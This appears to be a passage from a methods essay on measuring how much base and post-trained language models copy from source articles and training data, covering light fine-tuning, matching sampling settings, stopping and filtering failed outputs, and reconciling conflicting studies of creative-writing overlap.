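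The same experiment shows a practical risk of plain prompts. In 6.8% of outputs, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, usually until it reached the length limit. The share was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. If the phrase comes from the source, a few such outputs can raise the average copy rate considerably.

### Fine-tuning the base model lightly

A researcher can train the base model on examples until it does the task reliably, instead of searching for a prompt that works. About a thousand examples can be enough. Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general instructions with answers and 30 metaphors. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

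There is some evidence that testing a base model with prompts alone can miss what it has learned. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on long documents. On tasks such as ranking search results, the benefit of further training was clear only when they fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. They also say that book-length question answering and summarizing long documents would "fail completely" without fine-tuning. A comparison of long reports might have the same problem, though Yen and colleagues got usable results from base models by putting two examples in the prompt.

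Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training, so a fine-tuned model is no longer a base model and has already received part of the treatment under study. If the example summaries copy heavily, the model can learn to do the same. Gao and colleagues used UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT, which could pass on a post-trained model's habits much as URIAL's examples do. Their results also show that fine-tuning can change which model looks better. On some tasks, the checkpoints trained on the most long documents did well before fine-tuning and badly after it.

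How much a model learns from a few examples seems to depend on what it already tends to write. Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When they chose the model's favorite comparison, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the outputs. When they chose an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, the model never used it. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor before the model started using it. By analogy, light fine-tuning on conventional summaries could strengthen stock phrases the model already favors, so the outputs need checking against the fine-tuning examples as well as the source.

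Fine-tuning on human-written summaries may improve a base model's work without making it copy much more. Ziegler and colleagues' supervised model copied the openings of news articles about as often as the base model did, and far more of its summaries were accurate.

The lightly tuned model is most useful as a third model in the comparison, alongside the prompted base model and the fully post-trained one. The researcher can vary its training examples, just as with the examples in a few-shot prompt, by tuning one version on extractive summaries and another on abstractive ones. If both versions copy about the same amount from the source text, either can help show how the base model summarizes.

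## Matching sampling settings across models

Sampling settings determine how software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and they can greatly change the copy rate for the same model and prompt. Post-training usually concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens, so using identical settings for the base model and the post-trained model doesn't make their copy rates comparable.

### What the settings do

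A model's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit. Software turns the logits z into probabilities p with a formula that includes the temperature, T. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding.

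Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it may keep one token when that token has most of the probability, or hundreds when the probability is spread widely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the temperature before top-k. If software uses the same order for top-p, lowering the temperature can also make top-p keep fewer tokens, because fewer are needed to reach p.

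Three other settings discourage repetition. A repetition penalty lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared, usually by dividing the logit by the penalty if it is positive and multiplying if it is negative. A value of 1 turns it off. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already used, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each use. A value of 0 turns either of these off.

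### How settings lengthen copied passages

Suppose a model has begun to copy a sentence, and at each step the next source token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance of copying 11 tokens in a row is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds for the source token rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance of copying all 11 rises to 87%.

Now suppose post-training keeps the ranking of the two tokens the same but raises the source token's probability to 0.988 (odds of 81 to 1). The table gives each model's chance of copying the 11 tokens.

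| Setting | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 31% | 87% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63% | 98% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87% | over 99% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

With top-p at 0.9, the source token reaches the threshold alone, so the software discards the alternative and both models copy every time. (Software that requires the total to exceed 0.9 would keep the alternative here, but would discard it if the source token had a probability of 0.91.) Depending on the setting, a researcher could conclude that post-training nearly triples the chance of copying this passage or that it has no effect.

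A lower temperature doesn't always increase copying, because it makes the most likely token even more likely, and that token may not be the source's next word. If the model is at the start of a sentence and the source's next word has a probability of 0.4 against 0.6 for a paraphrase, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the source word's probability to 0.31. A lower temperature could therefore make copied passages rarer but longer. Density would reflect the extra length, while coverage might hardly change.

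### How much post-training sharpens the probabilities

Researchers usually measure the spread of a model's predictions by their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts average entropy into a "branching factor", exp(H). A model with a branching factor of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

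One study sampled from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, on tasks that included writing news and stories. Post-training reduced the branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The post-trained models used their chat templates, which may account for some of the gap.

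The post-training stage that reduced randomness most varied between models. On story writing, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. For the 13B version, fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A researcher comparing several checkpoints therefore has to check the randomness of each one.

Other recent measurements mostly agree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that entropy per token in the Zephyr family of models, measured on 200 questions, fell from 1.175 to 0.776 after DPO. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models chose among 30 numbers, and instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every matched pair. Adding a top-p of 0.95 changed little by comparison, so turning top-p off would not restore the lost variety. There may be exceptions, since *The Alignment Tax* also cites a finding that reinforcement learning with checkable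 answers raised entropy per token while making the final answers less varied.

The prompt matters as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions on different texts. The median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages without a template, equivalent to about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely choices. In further tests, the assistant format and the model's own wording each lowered entropy. The base model's entropy was about the same on text from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as on other models' text, and depended only modestly on the format.

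A post-trained model's next words would therefore probably be less predictable after the opening of a human-written essay than after an opening it had written itself. Temperatures that make two models equally random with one prompt may not do so with another.

A low temperature can also have a larger effect than the formula suggests. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the Llama base model continue web text at several temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat, but at lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, probably because predictable text makes the next token easier to predict. In a long report, a small difference in temperature could therefore lead to a large difference in randomness by the end.

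### The same settings affect quality differently

Yang and colleagues also tested accuracy on science and mathematics questions, using five worked examples in each prompt. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, post-trained | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
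| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |

The two 70-billion-parameter models are half a point apart at the most conservative setting and over 12 points apart at the loosest. The smaller post-trained model also lost a fifth of its accuracy, so post-training doesn't make every model robust to sampling settings.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B-v0.2. They varied temperature and top-p, with the repetition penalty fixed at 1.15, and scored the answers on MT-Bench. The base model was sensitive to the settings, especially temperature. At a temperature of 0, it did almost as well without examples as with the URIAL prompt. With URIAL, almost all settings gave similar scores, except for a temperature of 1 without top-p. The post-trained model's scores barely changed across settings.

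Good examples in the prompt may therefore make a base model less sensitive to temperature. But these tests measured answer quality, and temperature could still affect how much a model copies even when quality stays the same.

### Repetition penalties can suppress source copying

Base models often get stuck in loops, especially with greedy decoding, and a repetition penalty is a common remedy. In some software, however, the penalty also applies to words in the prompt. When the prompt contains an article, the penalty makes the model less likely to reuse the article's words, which reduces the copying that the study is meant to measure.

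The documentation for three common programs, Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, differs on this point. vLLM and SGLang run models quickly on many prompts. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* covers the Transformers library, and *Sampling Parameters* covers SGLang.

| Software | Setting | Where earlier uses count |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Repetition penalty | Prompt and output, unless the user excludes the prompt |
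| Hugging Face | Ban on repeated n-grams | Prompt and output |
| vLLM | Repetition penalty | Prompt and output |
| vLLM | Presence and frequency penalties | Output only |
| SGLang | Repetition penalty | "Previously generated tokens", which suggests output only |
| SGLang | Presence and frequency penalties | Output only |

The same setting can also change between versions. An earlier edition of SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* says that the repetition penalty applies to prompt tokens as well as output tokens. Other software applies the penalty only to recent tokens. LangChain gives a default window of 64 tokens for Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. If that window includes prompt tokens, the penalty would affect words near the end of a long article but not those at the beginning.

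The effect can be large. Suppose the source token's logit is 10 and the alternative's is 7.8, which gives the source token a probability of 0.9. A repetition penalty of 1.15 reduces its logit to 8.7 and its probability to 0.71, if the alternative hasn't appeared before. The chance of copying 11 tokens in a row falls from 31% to about 2% if every token has these probabilities.

If the logits were 20 and 17.8 instead, the probabilities without a penalty would be the same, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. But the penalty would reduce 20 to 17.4, which is below the alternative's 17.8. The source token's probability would fall to 0.40, and the chance of copying all 11 tokens would be about 1 in 25,000. With greedy decoding, the copying would stop at once. The same penalty can therefore affect two models very differently even when they start with identical probabilities.

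The effect is less extreme in real text, because the alternative word has often appeared in the article too, and then the penalty lowers both words' scores. But the penalty still favors words that aren't in the article, including wrong ones. A model penalized for repeating "$2.1 million" may print a different figure, which lowers both its copy rate and its accuracy.

URIAL's code uses a repetition penalty of 1.15, and Zhao and colleagues used the same value for base models in their main experiments to prevent loops. If a study of summaries applied the penalty only to the base model, it could find that post-training increases copying simply because the penalty had discouraged the base model from copying. Zhao and colleagues' scores wouldn't reveal this problem, since few of their test questions asked for a summary of a supplied document.

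A ban on repeated n-grams is even stricter. In Transformers it covers the prompt by default, so a ban on repeated three-token sequences stops the model from copying more than two tokens in a row. Hugging Face warns that banning repeated word pairs could limit an article about New York to one mention of the city's name. Despite its name, the "encoder repetition penalty" in Transformers makes words from the prompt more likely when set above 1, to discourage a summarizer from inventing things.

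Presence and frequency penalties that count only the output are safer, but they can distort long texts. After 50 uses of "the", a frequency penalty of 0.1 subtracts 5 from its logit, which cuts the odds of another "the" by a factor of about 150. A reduction that large would disrupt much ordinary prose as well as many copied phrases.

The simplest solution is to turn off all of these settings for both models and deal with loops afterwards. If a penalty is unavoidable, the researcher can check whether it covers the prompt by comparing the scores for the first output token before and after the penalty, both of which the Transformers library can return. Nothing has been generated at that point, so any difference must come from the prompt.

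### Sampling and copying from training data

Studies of base models suggest that more conservative sampling increases training-data copying. *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) examined four early models, including GPT-2. The models' short word sequences were less novel than those in human text, while their larger structures were at least as novel. Even so, some copied passages were more than 1,000 words long. Sampling settings that made the text more novel also tended to make it worse.

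Merrill and colleagues also found that more restrictive sampling made the text less novel, but Lu and colleagues found no clear effect of top-p. Neither McCoy's group nor Merrill's compared base models with their post-trained versions, so the size of the effect may differ after post-training.

Some models copy little with either greedy decoding or sampling. *Apertus* (2025) describes a test in which developers put passages from Project Gutenberg books into the pretraining data and then checked whether the base models reproduced them. Overlap stayed at the baseline level both with greedy decoding and with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. But the developers had trained these models with a method that skips some tokens to prevent memorization, so the result is weak evidence about how sampling affects models that have memorized more.

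The number of samples matters too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) searched the full training data of three base models for matches with their output. It generated ten continuations for each prompt, all at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The table shows how often it found a match of at least 50 tokens, as a range across four combinations of model and training corpus.

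| Prompt | Share of single outputs | Share of prompts with a match in any of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

If each output had an independent 9% chance of a long match, 61% of prompts would produce at least one in ten attempts. The actual share was at most 35.9%, so long matches must cluster on certain prompts. Ten outputs from one prompt therefore give much less information than ten outputs from different prompts. Barmina and colleagues allowed for this by keeping each prompt's outputs together when estimating uncertainty.

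Both models need the same number of outputs per prompt, and the researcher should report the average copy rate separately from the chance of finding at least one long copied passage. A post-trained model's outputs tend to resemble one another, so extra samples from it will probably contain fewer new copied passages than extra samples from a base model.

### Four ways to match the models

The easiest method is to use the same settings for both models, as Ziegler and colleagues did with temperature. It is simple to reproduce and leaves little room for choosing settings that give a preferred result. At a temperature of 1 with no cutoffs or penalties, it also gives a well-defined measure of how often each model copies when the software samples from that model's unaltered probabilities. However, the post-trained model will usually behave less randomly, and the base model's writing may be much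 worse.

Greedy decoding with both models is a useful special case because it depends only on which token ranks first. If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, the two models would write the same text, so any difference in copying must come from a change in ranking. However, greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, and *Apertus* reports that it caused repetitive text even in a recent base model.

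A second method uses the settings each developer recommends. This works well for estimating how much copied text users will see, because most of them won't change the settings. But any difference then combines the effect of post-training with the developer's choice of temperature, and a base model may have no recommended settings at all. By default, SGLang reads temperature, top-p and top-k from a file supplied with each model, so a researcher who leaves them blank may use this method by accident and give the two models different values.

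Matching entropy directly addresses the difference in randomness. The researcher generates trial outputs with the real prompts, calculates each model's average entropy after applying the temperature and cutoffs, and adjusts one model's temperature until the averages agree. This can bring two models close together. At a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, Yang and colleagues found branching factors of 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version on science and mathematics questions, though the gap on such questions may have been small to begin with.

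The main objection to matching entropy is that copying lowers it, because once a model has begun to repeat a sentence from the article, the next word is easy to predict. If a researcher raises the temperature of a model that copies a lot until its entropy matches the other model's, this could remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Calculating entropy only for words outside copied passages would reduce this problem. Even then, two models can have the same average entropy while one is uncertain about facts and the other about phrasing.

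A sweep runs both models at several temperatures, records the quality and copy rate at each, and compares copy rates where the quality is equal. In this invented result, quality is a score from 1 to 10:

| Temperature | Base: quality / density | Post-trained: quality / density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 / 8.0 | 7.2 / 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 / 5.0 | 7.1 / 6.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 / 2.5 | 7.0 / 6.0 |

At a temperature of 1, the post-trained model's density, a measure of copying, is more than twice the base model's. But the base model's summaries are much worse at that setting. When both models score 7.0 for quality, the post-trained model has a density of 6.0 and the base model has 8.0, so post-training seems to reduce copying.

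I think a sweep is usually the best choice, because it prevents a model from seeming original just by writing badly. But it needs a measure of quality that doesn't reward copying. If raters judge accuracy by looking for familiar sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have done, equal scores won't mean equal quality. The post-trained model may also do better at every temperature, leaving no point where the two are equally good. The researcher should then report both curves without extrapolating either beyond the measured scores.

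A sweep also requires more summaries. With four temperatures, two models, 200 articles and five outputs per article, the researcher has to generate 8,000. But they can then compare the models at the same settings for each temperature, and if they also record entropy, they can use the same outputs to compare the models at similar levels of randomness.

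## Output length, stopping and failed outputs

A base model often keeps writing after the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers join documents into long sequences with an end-of-text token between them, so the model learns to predict that token only where a document ends. On a web page, related stories, reader comments or a copyright notice usually follow a summary, so a model that writes these is continuing the page correctly.

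Details of the training code can also make base models of similar ability differ greatly in how often they run on after answering. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a Baidu checkpoint whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, fell from 47.3 to 25.1 after further pretraining, while its other 15 benchmark scores rose. On the questions with a fixed set of answers, 62.7% of the outputs that began with the right answer went on to something else, and about 60% of these additions opened a new web document. The data contained end-of-text tokens, but the training code had left them out of the loss. When the researchers included them in the loss again, only 0.3% of such outputs ran on and the BBH score rose to 66.4, although the share of outputs that began with the right answer hardly changed.

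### What the model adds

If a base model keeps writing after it finishes its output, what it adds depends on the prompt. After a few-shot template, it will most likely add another example, with invented notes and a report on them. After a "TL;DR:" line, it may add a new article or a comment thread. These additions usually lower the rate of source copying, while a reprint of the article raises it. A new article or example can also contain recited training data, which would count against the model in a corpus search even if the summary itself was original.

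The model may also get stuck in a loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why some loops never end. Suppose a model has repeated a 20-token sentence several times and gives each token of the next copy a probability of 0.99. With unaltered sampling, the chance of another full copy is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the loop lasts about 4.5 more copies on average. A top-p of 0.9 removes every alternative to the repeated token, so the loop runs until the token limit.

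Chen and Wang tested this by repeating short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven instruction-tuned models. With a top-p of 0.9, the models could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages. With unaltered sampling, this happened for none of them. When writing freely, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of the structured prompts and none of the prose ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 16% of the structured prompts and 7% of the prose ones. A report template full of fixed labels may therefore cause more loops than a plain article, though the study included no base models.

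A loop makes the output more repetitive, but whether it raises or lowers the source-copying scores depends on which words it repeats. The invented 50-word summary used earlier has a coverage of 0.60 and a density of 4.24. If the model then repeats its 12-word copied fragment 20 times, coverage rises to 0.93 and density to 10.7. If it instead repeats 12 words that don't occur in the article 20 times, coverage falls to 0.10 and density to 0.73. The 50 words before the loop are the same in both cases, so repetition within the output needs its own measure.

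### Ways to end the text

A stop string is text that makes the software end generation when the model prints it. For the few-shot reports, "END OF REPORT" and "=== REPORT" would both work. The software should remove the string before anyone counts words. A blank line works as a stop string for a one-paragraph summary, but it cuts off a longer report after its first paragraph. A stop string also does nothing if the model follows the report with other text that doesn't contain the string, such as "14 comments".

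A stop string is more reliable when the template has a closing heading, because the examples in the prompt show where the heading belongs. If the prompt has no examples, its first lines can include the closing words ("Each report ends with the words END OF REPORT"). The measured text then ends where the model finished the report, and its length varies naturally.

A token limit stops generation at a fixed length, whether or not the answer is complete. If the limit is too high, comments and new articles get into the measured text. If it is too low, it cuts off the answer, possibly in the middle of a copied passage, which shortens the longest copied fragment. It can also hide a failure to stop, because an output that would have run on for pages looks like an ordinary summary with a broken last sentence. Recording whether each output ended with an end-of-text token, a stop string or the limit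 takes almost no effort and shows which outputs were cut off.

Trimming an output back to its last complete sentence repairs a broken ending and removes at most one unfinished sentence. It can't remove a comment thread, since comments also contain complete sentences. Ziegler and colleagues used a stricter rule, rejecting samples without a line break.

Any trimming rule should apply to both models, even though it will change the base model's outputs more. Trimming also removes a real difference between them, because post-training teaches models when to stop. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code models on answers that ended exactly where the missing code ended. They then scored only the first lines of each output, so that better stopping would not be counted as better code.

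### Changing the probability of ending

Another approach is to make the end-of-text token more likely as the answer gets longer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, combined this with two other hand-written rules and applied them to the base model Llama-2-7B without any training:

- **Ending.** The score of the end-of-text token rises by 0.06 for each token of the response. After 50 tokens, this multiplies the odds of ending by about 20, and after 250 tokens by more than 3 million.
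- **Repetition.** Every token already used loses 1.5 points, which divides its odds by about 4.5.
- **Fixed changes.** Fifteen tokens become more or less likely throughout. For example, "I" and "should" become less likely, because the base model often used them to refuse a request, and list markers become more likely.

A language model then compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

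| Rules applied to the base model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except ending | 10.4% |
| All except repetition | 14.3% |
| All except the fixed changes | 16.3% |

Much of the base model's apparent failure to follow instructions therefore came from repeating itself, starting in the wrong way or failing to stop. Even with the rules, it still did much worse than the tuned model. Hewitt and colleagues didn't measure copying.

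The ending rule is fairly safe for a study of copying. It leaves the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged, so it affects where a text ends but not how the model words it. But its strength determines the length. All the answers in the study ended before 250 tokens, so a thousand-word report would need the odds of ending to rise much more slowly.

The repetition rule is riskier because the printed code also penalizes words from the user's request. The paper describes the rule as covering the response so far, but the code starts counting at the user's turn. If the request contained an article, the rule would discourage the model from copying the article's words, as other repetition penalties that cover the prompt do.

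### How length distorts copy measures

Even when both models stop properly, one may write more than the other, and the extra length can raise or lower density. If each model copies half of its summary in one unbroken passage, coverage is 0.5 for both, but density is 12.5 for a 50-word summary (25²/50) and 50 for a 200-word one (100²/200). If each summary instead contains the same 20-word quotation and nothing else from the article, density is 8 for the 50-word summary and 2 for the 200-word one.

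The chance of finding at least one long match also grows with length. If each 100-word stretch independently has a 2% chance of containing one, a 200-word text has a 4% chance and a 1,000-word text has an 18% chance.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found a similar problem with measures of repetition across summaries. Average summary length for the same news articles ranged from 55 words for GPT-4 to 133 for StableLM, whose summaries scored as the least diverse, probably because they were the longest. The researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest to make the scores comparable. They call this crude, partly because adding a model can mean recalculating every score, and recommend always reporting length next to the scores.

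For longer texts, equal-length windows discard less text. The researcher picks a length that nearly all outputs reach, such as 200 words, divides each output into windows of that length, and calculates coverage and density for each window. Averaging the scores within each output first keeps long outputs from counting more than short ones. Davydov and colleagues compared base and tuned models this way, at ten lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.

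Copying isn't spread evenly through a text, so the opening window may not represent the whole, though using it alone would be simpler. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a set of hospital summaries in which 89% of the copied fragments were one or two words long, but the average density was 13.1 because a few fragments were very long. The longest usually came first, because doctors tend to copy the opening description of the patient from an earlier note. News summaries may have a similar pattern if they begin with the article's first sentence. Reporting the first, middle and last windows separately would show any such pattern.

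Using windows also doesn't make a short summary equivalent to part of a long one. The first 200 words of a thousand-word report may be only an introduction, while a 200-word report has to cover everything. It is better to generate outputs of similar length from the start, even if the prompt has to ask for a different length from the one wanted. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked for 25 words to get about 50.

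### Deciding which outputs failed

Some outputs will still not be summaries, and a researcher has to decide what to do with them. Post-trained models fail too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) shows that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, when given an unreadable string, wrote that it should ask for clarification but then analyzed the string until it reached a limit of about 20,000 tokens.

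Other models stop too early. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on texts with many parts, such as a diary with an entry for every day of the year. Llama-3.1-8B completed 93.5% of the parts when the target length was about 16,000 tokens, and 77.6% at 32,000. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that the answer would be long, and gave only a few examples. These models are now old, but it is still worth checking for incomplete reports.

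The rules for rejecting an output should be fixed before anyone calculates a copy rate, and shouldn't use overlap with the source. For a 200-word summary, they might be:

- The text ended before the token limit.
- It has between 120 and 300 words.
- No run of 30 words occurs more than twice.
- A reader who hasn't seen the article, and doesn't know which model wrote the text, recognizes it as a summary.

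The rule for detecting loops has to suit the length of the text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. That works for long chains of reasoning, but a 20-word sentence would have to repeat for about 410 words to meet the threshold, so the rule would miss most loops in a short summary.

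Even rules that ignore copying can remove copied and original texts at different rates. In this invented case, an output counts as copied if it contains a run of at least 20 words from the article:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Passed | 60 | 98 |
| Copied, among those that passed | 12 (20%) | 29 (30%) |
| Copied, among those rejected | 25 of 40 | 1 of 2 |
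| Copied, among all outputs | 37 (37%) | 30 (30%) |

Post-training seems to raise the copy rate from 20% to 30% after filtering, but to lower it from 37% to 30% before filtering. The base model's rejected outputs include 25 copied texts, which could be reprinted articles that were too long to pass. Excluding them makes sense if the question is how much the model copies when it summarizes. But some may have been attempted summaries that turned into copying, in which case the filter has removed the behavior under study.

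Too many base outputs failed for the filtered figures to establish which model copies more when it summarizes. If all 40 rejected base outputs had been proper summaries, any number of them might have contained copying, so the base model's rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. The post-trained model's range is only 29% to 31%, well inside the base model's. The best remedy is a prompt that produces fewer failed outputs.

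Failures may also occur mostly on the hardest articles. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as something models fall back on when they are uncertain what comes next. Pipis and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, a small reasoning model looped on 51% of hard mathematics problems and 13% of easy ones. If the same is true of summaries, filtering out failed outputs leaves the base model with easier articles than the post-trained model. Comparing the two only on articles where both passed corrects this. Regenerating until an output passes keeps every article in the sample, but it still selects among the model's possible answers, so the number of attempts belongs in the results.

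A study by Davydov and colleagues shows unequal filtering in practice. For a rewriting task, they kept only outputs with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.25, which measures shared wording with a reference rewrite. This left 238 outputs from the base version of SmolLM2-1.7B, while the tuned version reached the study's cap of 1,000. The filter may also keep outputs that simply repeat the original text, because a good rewrite shares words with the original.

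To check how filtering affects the free-writing scores, they read 50 outputs from each of four SmolLM2 models and removed the incoherent ones (16% for the larger base model and 12% for its tuned version). The scores shifted slightly, but the pattern across models stayed the same. Fifty outputs per model is a small sample, but publishing the number removed and both sets of scores lets readers judge how much the filter matters.

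## Why studies of copying from training data disagree

Two studies have compared base models with their post-trained versions on creative writing. Lu and colleagues found that post-trained models repeated more wording from the web, while Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, found that a post-trained model repeated less. The studies used different models, sampling settings and corpora, any of which could have affected the results.

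### Similar tests, opposite results

Lu and colleagues gave models the opening sentences of passages from recent novels and had them write a few more paragraphs. The researchers searched RedPajama, a corpus of 900 million web documents, for the models' wording and calculated the Creativity Index, which falls as more of a text matches the corpus. After post-training, the index was 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches counted, and 8.9% lower when close paraphrases counted too. The second difference is less certain (p = 0.01, against p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for the first).

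Chen and colleagues borrowed their writing tasks from that study but used newer models. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute trained from it. Their main measure was the share of 11-grams in the output that also occur in the Pile. Averaged over stories, poems and speeches, this share was 17.3% for the base model and 8.7% for Tülu 3.

| | Lu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
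|---|---|---|
| Base models | davinci-002, Llama 2, OLMo | Llama 3.1 |
| Post-trained models | text-davinci-003, ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, OLMo Instruct | Tülu 3 |
| Size of open models | Largest available | 8 billion parameters |
| Writing | Novels | Stories, poems, speeches |
| Temperature | Not stated | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Length limit | 288 tokens | Not stated |
| Corpus | RedPajama | The Pile |

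The OpenAI models are the least certain match between base and post-trained models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes davinci-002 as a model without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so it seems to be a base model. But Lu and colleagues give no evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 from davinci-002.

Chen and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The table shows the 11-gram overlap at each stage.

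| Writing | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| Poems | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Speeches | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning slightly raised the overlap for stories and speeches, and the later stages lowered it for all three kinds of writing. The study didn't test a checkpoint between preference training and reinforcement learning, so it can't show which of them caused the drop. It also gives no margin of error for these figures, and the small rises could be due to chance.

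The paper's figures for the supervised model are inconsistent. One table gives its average overlap as 15.0%, but the three figures above average 16.7%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore lowered the average by either 2.3 or 0.6 percentage points. The fully trained model's average is 8.7% in both tables.

### The choice of measure

The difference in measures between the two headline results doesn't explain the disagreement about fiction. Chen and colleagues also report a version of the Creativity Index that averages originality over lengths of 5 to 11 words instead of summing it over 5 to 12. For stories, this score rose 29%, from 0.378 for the base model to 0.488 for the fully trained one, while Lu and colleagues found a loss of about the same size for novels.

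The choice of measure matters more for speeches. Their 11-gram overlap fell by a quarter after post-training, but their Creativity Index rose by only 1%. At every stage, over 97% of the 5-grams in the speeches occurred in the Pile, so post-training mostly reduced the longer matches.

These percentages may not be comparable with those from other studies. Chen and colleagues report that 99% of the 5-grams in the base model's stories occur in the Pile, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that only about 25% of the 5-grams in human puzzle solutions do. The texts are very different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Chen and colleagues may have counted the words covered by matches instead of the matching n-grams.

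### The prompts

Neither paper includes a separate prompt for base models. Lu and colleagues list only direct requests, such as "Please write a few paragraphs for a novel starting with the following prompt". Chen and colleagues give no prompt for the creative-writing tasks, but their released code may contain one.

If the base models received these requests unchanged, some of their outputs may not have been stories, which could have raised or lowered the overlap. Neither paper reports how good the base models' stories were or how many outputs failed, so the prompt could have affected either result.

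Lu and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompt mattered, but only with ChatGPT. Requests that encouraged originality, including one to "be bold and creative", made no significant difference to the Creativity Index (p = 0.23).

This is weak evidence about base models, because ChatGPT probably treated every version as the same request for a story. All the versions were also direct requests, so the check didn't compare requests with continuation framing.

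Even post-trained models can respond differently to the same kind of instruction. When Chen and colleagues added a system prompt asking for completely original text, Tülu 3's overlap fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%. In Aerni and colleagues' study, a similar instruction more than halved the overlap of Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 models.

The prompt is a less likely explanation for the drop between the two Tülu 3 checkpoints. Both had already learned to follow requests, so a poorly chosen prompt should have affected them less than it would affect the base model.

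### The sampling settings

Both studies seem to have used the same sampling settings for base and post-trained models, which usually leaves the base model choosing more randomly.

There is direct evidence of this for creative writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how predictable models' continuations were to the models themselves. In 18 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset, the continuations became significantly more predictable after instruction tuning. A model that produces more predictable text will probably use common phrases more often, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' result.

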